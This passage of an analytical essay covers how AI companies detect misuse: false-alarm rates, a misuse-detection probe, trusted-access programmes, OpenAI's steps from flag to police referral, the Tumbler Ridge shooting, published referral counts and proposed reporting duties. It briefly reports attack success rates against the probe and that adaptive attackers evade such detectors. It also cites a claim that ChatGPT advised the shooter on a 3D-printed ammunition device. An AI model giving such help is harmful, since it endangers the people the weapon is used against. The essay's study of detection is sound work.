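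### Why this is harder than searching for a face

Adding misuse detectors increases false alarms much as lengthening a watchlist does, although these detectors usually have no watchlist themselves. If a company runs ten detectors for ten kinds of harm and each wrongly flags 0.1% of users, together they will wrongly flag up to 1% of users.

People also disagree about who is a target. A face match can usually be checked against an identity document, but no document shows what someone intended to do with an answer. When pairs of people judged the cases in *PreAct-Bench*, their agreement averaged only 0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In the tests by Mariaccia and colleagues, GPT-4 flagged every harmful prompt about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but only 30% of those that sought forbidden expert advice, possibly because its standard of harm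 differed from the one used in the tests.

The tests of the Beam probe avoid some of this disagreement. A model labelled each chunk using a series of policy questions, and the researchers left the chunk out of the scoring if different plausible answers led to different verdicts. Excluding these chunks is sensible for training a detector, but it removes many of the cases that would be hardest in practice, so the published error rates may be too low.

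Users can also adapt. Someone on a police watchlist has the same face at every camera, but a person whose request fails can try a different approach. When researchers replayed attacks that had already succeeded against Beam, the probe reduced the overall success rate from 8.3% to 0.6%, but the attacker had never faced the probe and so couldn't have learned from it. Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. A recall figure can therefore go out of date quickly, while false alarms continue because harmless users have no reason to change how they write.

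The greatest difficulty in detecting cybersecurity misuse is that defenders do much the same work as attackers. Both look for weaknesses in software and test whether they can exploit them. Alfano and colleagues report that in October 2026 AI models found critical vulnerabilities in widely used software, and that a general increase in cyberattacks followed. A company that blocked all requests to find or test vulnerabilities would hinder the people repairing them. At its loose threshold, the Beam probe flagged 5.7% of harmless cybersecurity requests, about ten times the rate for ordinary coding sessions, even though a session contains far more text than a request.

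### Identity checks and trusted access

Companies can change whom they screen as well as how. In a trusted-access programme, a company offers its most dangerous capabilities only to people or organisations it has approved, for example after checking their identity and the work they do. Everyone else gets a more restricted version.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rates the company's recent model Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level that none of its earlier models had reached. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find new vulnerabilities and work out attacks on many well-defended systems largely on its own. Fried (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that OpenAI planned to release the model broadly but let only a limited group of testers use its full power.

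Such a programme changes the base rates. Suppose a million people ask for advanced help with computer security, and 1,000 of them are malicious. The detector catches 90% of the malicious users and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The company then approves 80% of the legitimate users and, by mistake, 2% of the malicious ones.

| Group | Legitimate | Malicious | Base rate | Wrong flags | Correct flags | Precision |
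|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, before the checks | 999,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 49,950 | 900 | 1.8% |
| Approved users | 799,200 | 20 | 1 in 40,000 | 39,960 | 18 | 0.05% |
| Everyone else | 199,800 | 980 | 1 in 205 | 9,990 | 882 | 8.1% |

Sorting people into groups helps only if the company treats the groups differently. If it screens both groups the same way, it will still flag 49,950 legitimate users. If it stopped acting on this detector's flags for approved users, it would avoid 80% of those wrong flags and lose only 18 of the 900 correct ones.

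That would be a bad trade-off if the 20 malicious users with full access could do more damage than the other 980 together. A compromise is to keep monitoring approved users with a higher threshold, or to check whether their activity matches the work they described when they applied. For example, if a security firm said it would test its clients' networks, reviewers can ask it to show that a client agreed to a test, which is evidence the conversation alone can't provide.

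Restricting everyone else also makes a miss less harmful, because a malicious user whom the detector overlooks will gain less from an ordinary version that can't carry out the most dangerous tasks. By the cost formula used for bank payments, a less harmful miss justifies a higher threshold, which means fewer false alarms for people who never applied.

The checks also make errors. In the example, the company fails to approve 199,800 legitimate users. Many of them would probably be students, independent researchers or people without the right documents. Each would still have a 5% chance of being wrongly flagged, and reviewers might take that flag more seriously because it came from the group with more malicious users. Identity checks also collect sensitive data about everyone who applies, and they establish identity rather than intent. An approved employee can turn malicious, and a thief can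 take over an approved account.

Approval is most useful where legitimate users are few and easy to verify, as in professional security testing. It would help much less in finding someone planning violence, because making threats or planning violence does not require any special capability that a company could withhold, and no register lists the many people who write about violence for harmless reasons.

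## From a flagged AI user to a ban or a police report

When an AI company suspects that a user is planning violence, it can end the conversation, close the account or call the police. Mistakenly reporting someone to the police does far more harm than mistakenly ending a chat, so a report should require stronger evidence. OpenAI described how it moves from one step to the next in its April 2026 statement on community safety.

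| Step | What leads to it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Automated flag | Signs of a possible rule violation or harmful activity | Trained staff read the conversation |
| Human review | The flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time | Staff dismiss the flag, escalate it or find a violation |
| Ban | A serious violation, such as using ChatGPT to help commit violence | OpenAI closes the user's accounts and tries to stop new ones; the user can appeal |
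| Closer investigation | Signs of potentially serious harm in the real world | Staff assess the risk against structured criteria, with outside experts in difficult cases |
| Police referral | An "imminent and credible risk of harm to others" | OpenAI notifies the police |

The criterion for calling the police has two parts, credibility and imminence. A detailed plan for next year may be credible but not imminent. OpenAI says its criteria are flexible because a user may be dangerous without mentioning a target, a weapon or a date.

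OpenAI is also adding milder responses. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such endings, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), a summary of an OpenAI post of 30 October. Since July, OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates their teenager's account over violence, according to Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026). OpenAI has not defined the warning signs or published how many chats it ends or how many accounts it pauses or bans.

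### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged an account for conversations involving gun violence. Staff reviewed the account, and the company closed it without telling the police. On 10 February 2026 the account's owner, aged 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

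OpenAI does not dispute its part in these events. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that staff had not identified "credible and imminent planning" when they closed the account. O'Leary also disclosed that the user had opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but it discovered this account only after the killer's name became public. The ban had therefore also failed, and a lower threshold for calling the police would not have fixed that.

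The letter adds that OpenAI had revised its referral criteria "several months ago" and would report the same account if it were discovered today. Global News asked exactly when the revision took effect, after the company had not answered similar questions. The date matters because, if OpenAI changed the criteria before the attack, rechecking accounts it had closed under the old criteria might have brought this user to police attention in time.

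Other claims come from plaintiffs suing the company. McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, counts 41 cases, brought by bereaved families, survivors, the province and the school district. The plaintiffs say two employees who reviewed the account believed the user posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. British Columbia alleges in its complaint of 21 September that the company's leaders decided against it, according to Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*.

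OpenAI denies that certain executives took part in the decision, as the South Korean lawyer Jung (2026) notes in *OpenAI Suspended an Account over Gun Violence but Did Not Report It*. Jung adds that nobody has yet proved how specific the conversations were, who decided not to report them, or whether a report would have prevented the attack. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not alerting the police, but an apology does not establish legal liability.

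The plaintiffs also blame the chatbot's design, which they say encouraged violent thinking. Mother Jones, an American magazine, reported, citing unnamed sources, that ChatGPT had advised the user on how to improve a 3D-printed ammunition device. On 3 December a US judge ordered the release of the user's chat logs on 8 December, except those about weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The logs may show how specific the threats were, but not what the police would have done with a report.

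### Why one miss cannot set the threshold

Knowing what happened later, almost anyone would want OpenAI to have reported this account. Whether the company should report every account that looks similar depends on how many there are and what their owners go on to do.

Suppose OpenAI closed a number of similar accounts without telling the police, and only one owner later killed someone. The table shows the rate of killing that one case would imply for different numbers of accounts. The last column uses the same 95% interval for a single event as the earlier table of police deployments.

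| Similar accounts | Observed rate of killers | Plausible long-run rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 18 |
| 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 79,000 to 1 in 360 |
| 50,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 2 million to 1 in 9,000 |

Reporting all such accounts would be an easy decision if there were 100 of them, but if there were 50,000, the police would have to look into 49,999 other people to find one killer. Even a company that knew the exact number could not estimate the risk well from one case.

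The observed rate may also be too high, because the public learned about this group of accounts only when one of its members killed people. Or it may be too low, because other users may have hurt someone without anyone connecting the crime to a closed account.

In March 2026, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, told Altman that OpenAI should re-examine every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the national police (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). A published count from that review would show how many people a lower threshold affects.

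Learning what those people did next is harder. OpenAI could give the details of closed accounts to an independent statistics agency, which would compare them with later convictions for violence and publish only the totals. Most companies don't know every user's real name, so some matches would fail. Serious attacks are also rare, so the agency would need several years of accounts. If one account owner in 1,000 became violent, 2,000 accounts would include only about two cases.

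### The published counts

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about one for every five million users if ChatGPT had a billion users. The company also publishes how many child-safety reports it makes and how often governments ask it for data. Most of the figures below come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*.

| Count | Period | Number | Who starts it |
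|---|---|---|---|
| Referrals to law enforcement | July to September 2026 | Over 200 | OpenAI |
| Child-safety reports | January to June 2026 | 126,597 | OpenAI |
| Requests for account details, such as names and payments | January to June 2026 | 620 | Governments |
| Requests for the content of conversations | January to June 2026 | 146 | Governments |
| Emergency requests | January to June 2026 | 28 | Governments |

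Allowing for the different periods, OpenAI made about 300 child-safety reports for every police referral. This ratio is a poor measure of how common the two dangers are, because the company sends child-safety reports under different rules and counts them differently. OpenAI says it may submit several reports about one user or image, and that the total includes follow-ups to earlier reports, so the number of people reported is probably smaller. The total has risen by 69% in a year, from 75,027 in the first half of 2025, but more users or better detection could explain that as easily as more abuse.

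The referral figure has no such explanation. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI didn't give an earlier figure for comparison, the countries involved, the number of conversations it had screened or the number of arrests that followed. Outsiders would need the number of flags and bans to work out how selective OpenAI's reviewers are, and estimating precision requires knowing the outcomes.

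OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and its post links to two news stories as evidence. One is about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, whom the authorities accuse of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

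His lawyer says he is innocent and that OpenAI handed over only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. Replies can matter a great deal because they may show whether the user was making a plan or writing a story. Precision is also hard to measure in such cases, because if the police detain someone before an attack, nobody can be certain that the attack would have happened.

OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and to update it every six months. It has promised "relevant data" but has not committed to including bans, referrals by country or outcomes.

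### What a lower threshold would send to the police

The next table shows the estimated effect of reporting more people. Apart from the 200 reports in the first row, all its figures are assumptions. The assumptions are that each quarter OpenAI also bans 2,000 accounts over violence without reporting them, and that reviewers find another 20,000 worrying but not serious enough to ban. The assumed share of future attackers is 5% among the people OpenAI reports now, 0.2% among those it only bans and 0.005% among the other 20,000. A report is assumed to take the police ten hours, and an officer to have 375 hours a quarter for this work.

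| Whom the company reports | Reports a quarter | Future attackers among them | Other people reported for each attacker added | Officers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those it reports now | 200 | 10 | 19 | 5 |
| Everyone it bans over violence as well | 2,200 | 14 | 499 | 59 |
| Everyone its reviewers find worrying as well | 22,200 | 15 | 19,999 | 592 |

The fourth column is the most useful for choosing a threshold, because it covers only the people each change adds. Reporting every ban would add reports on four more attackers and 1,996 other people. The share of all reports that concern a real attacker would fall from 5% to 0.6%, but among the added reports it would be only 0.2%.

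Finding an attacker also doesn't always prevent the attack. If a report enabled the police to prevent one in four attacks, reporting every ban would prevent one more attack every three months, but would also produce about 2,000 mistaken reports in that time. Many people would accept that if a mistaken report led to a short conversation with an officer, but few would if it led to 54 days in custody. The right threshold for reporting therefore depends on what the police do with a report as well as on how accurate the company is.

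These results depend heavily on the assumed number of attackers. If 2% of the banned users were future attackers, instead of 0.2%, each additional attacker would come with only 49 other people, and the case for reporting every ban would be strong. It is therefore important to know what banned users go on to do. The blanket rule in the last row is harder to defend under any plausible assumption, because the reviewers have already judged those 20,000 cases to be the least dangerous. They will sometimes be wrong, especially as people tend to miss rare targets, but the rule would report many harmless people for each mistake it corrected.

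### Reports of child abuse images

Internet companies already report large numbers of users over images of child sexual abuse. American law requires them to report such material once they know about it, but it doesn't require them to search for it. The reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which reviews them and sends them to the police.

Companies find these images in two ways. One is hash-matching, the list search described earlier, which finds copies of known images. Someone has already examined each listed image and judged it illegal, so a match is strong evidence of what the file contains.

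New images are not on any list, so a classifier has to judge whether a picture shows a child and whether it is sexual. A parent's photograph of a toddler in the bath can mislead it, and so can a picture of an adult who looks young. This is trait detection, which depends on context the picture may not contain.

Even with this evidence, Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office found that nearly half of the roughly 205,000 reports it received from NCMEC in 2024 were not relevant under German criminal law. That share is not the software's error rate, because an image can be illegal in one country but legal in another, and a person may have reviewed the report before it reached Germany. But it shows how much work is left to the police.

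Reports about planned violence will probably do worse. Finding such plans is more like classifying new images than hash-matching, because there is no list of known threats to compare a conversation with. An illegal image is usually also evidence of a crime that has already happened, so police know what they are looking for. A violent conversation is at best a clue to a crime that may never happen, and police have to work out whether the person meant it.

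The clearing house may be the most useful part of the precedent. OpenAI has promised the Canadian government that it will set up direct contacts with Canadian police, but a clearing house that received reports from every AI company could notice when several had flagged the same person. It could also employ specialists in assessing threats and publish how many reports proved justified. The drawback is that another organisation would hold sensitive conversations, most of them from people who will never hurt anyone.

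### Should the law require companies to report?

In February 2026, Canada's justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened new legislation unless OpenAI quickly changed its approach, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. Niki Sharma, then British Columbia's attorney general, later proposed changing the federal Criminal Code to make people accountable for what AI systems do.

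The lawsuits could create a duty without a new law. They rely on *Tarasoff*, a 1976 decision by California's highest court that psychotherapists must protect people their patients threaten. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argues that the same duty applies to OpenAI because ChatGPT acted like a therapist for some users, including the killer. OpenAI replied in November that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. It also argues that the US constitution protects conversations with a chatbot as free speech, and has asked the judge to dismiss every case. No court has yet applied *Tarasoff* to an AI company.

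The European Union's Digital Services Act requires hosting services, which store information for their users, to tell the authorities promptly if they learn of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Suspicion is a lower standard than OpenAI's "imminent and credible risk", but it is less clear whether the Act covers private conversations with a chatbot. In South Korea, Jung writes, no statute requires private platforms to report plans for ordinary violent crime. A company that reports voluntarily may have to justify doing so under data-protection law by showing that someone's life or safety was in urgent danger.

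The argument for a duty to report is strongest when a company's staff have already read a conversation and found it alarming. Reporting it at that point takes the company little effort, and lives may depend on it. The police can also add evidence that the company lacks, such as whether the person owns a gun or has a history of violence, which helps much more than a second reading of the same conversation.

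Reporting every ban in the example above would occupy about 59 officers across all the countries where people use ChatGPT, which seems manageable despite opponents' worry that reports would overwhelm the police. But a badly designed reporting duty could lead companies to report far more people. If a company faced a large penalty for each missed attacker and none for a mistaken report, it would do best to report almost everyone. Lawmakers could limit this by requiring a human review before each report and penalising careless ones.

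A duty that begins when a company learns of a threat could also discourage screening because, as Jung observes, a company that screens conversations may face more liability than one that never looks. To prevent this, the law would have to require a minimum level of screening or protect companies that screen carefully but make an honest mistake. Compulsory screening would itself be a large intrusion on privacy.

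Wrongful visits are a more serious objection, because they harm people who have done nothing but write. An armed visit to someone in distress can end badly. A clearing house with mental health staff could refer many of these people to a doctor or social worker instead, although someone who never intended violence may still resent the call.

Users might also stop confiding in chatbots if they fear being reported. Some of them would be people with violent thoughts who want help not acting on them, and a chatbot can direct them to help only if they are willing to talk. Attackers might also hide their plans. In the example, reporting every ban raises the number of attackers reported from 10 to 14. If four of those 14 kept their plans to themselves, the gain would disappear, but most of the extra reports would remain. Patients haven't abandoned therapy in the half century that therapists have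 worked under a duty to protect, but a patient usually knows and trusts the therapist, and therapists don't use software to scan the conversations of hundreds of millions of people.

In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the Canadian law professor Geist (2026) would rather make companies explain their safety policies than have them report more users. Transparency alone would not have stopped the Tumbler Ridge attack. OpenAI is also resisting some disclosure in court, where it is challenging an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner for documents related to the shooting (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

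Lawmakers could first require companies to publish how many accounts they flagged, reviewed, banned and referred to the police each quarter, and what the police found. Lawmakers need these numbers to write a sensible reporting duty. In the meantime, a narrow duty could cover cases in which trained reviewers conclude that someone poses a credible threat of serious violence, even if they see no sign that it is imminent. If the plaintiffs' account of the two reviewers is true, the Tumbler Ridge case would have gone to the police under that rule nearly eight months before the attack.
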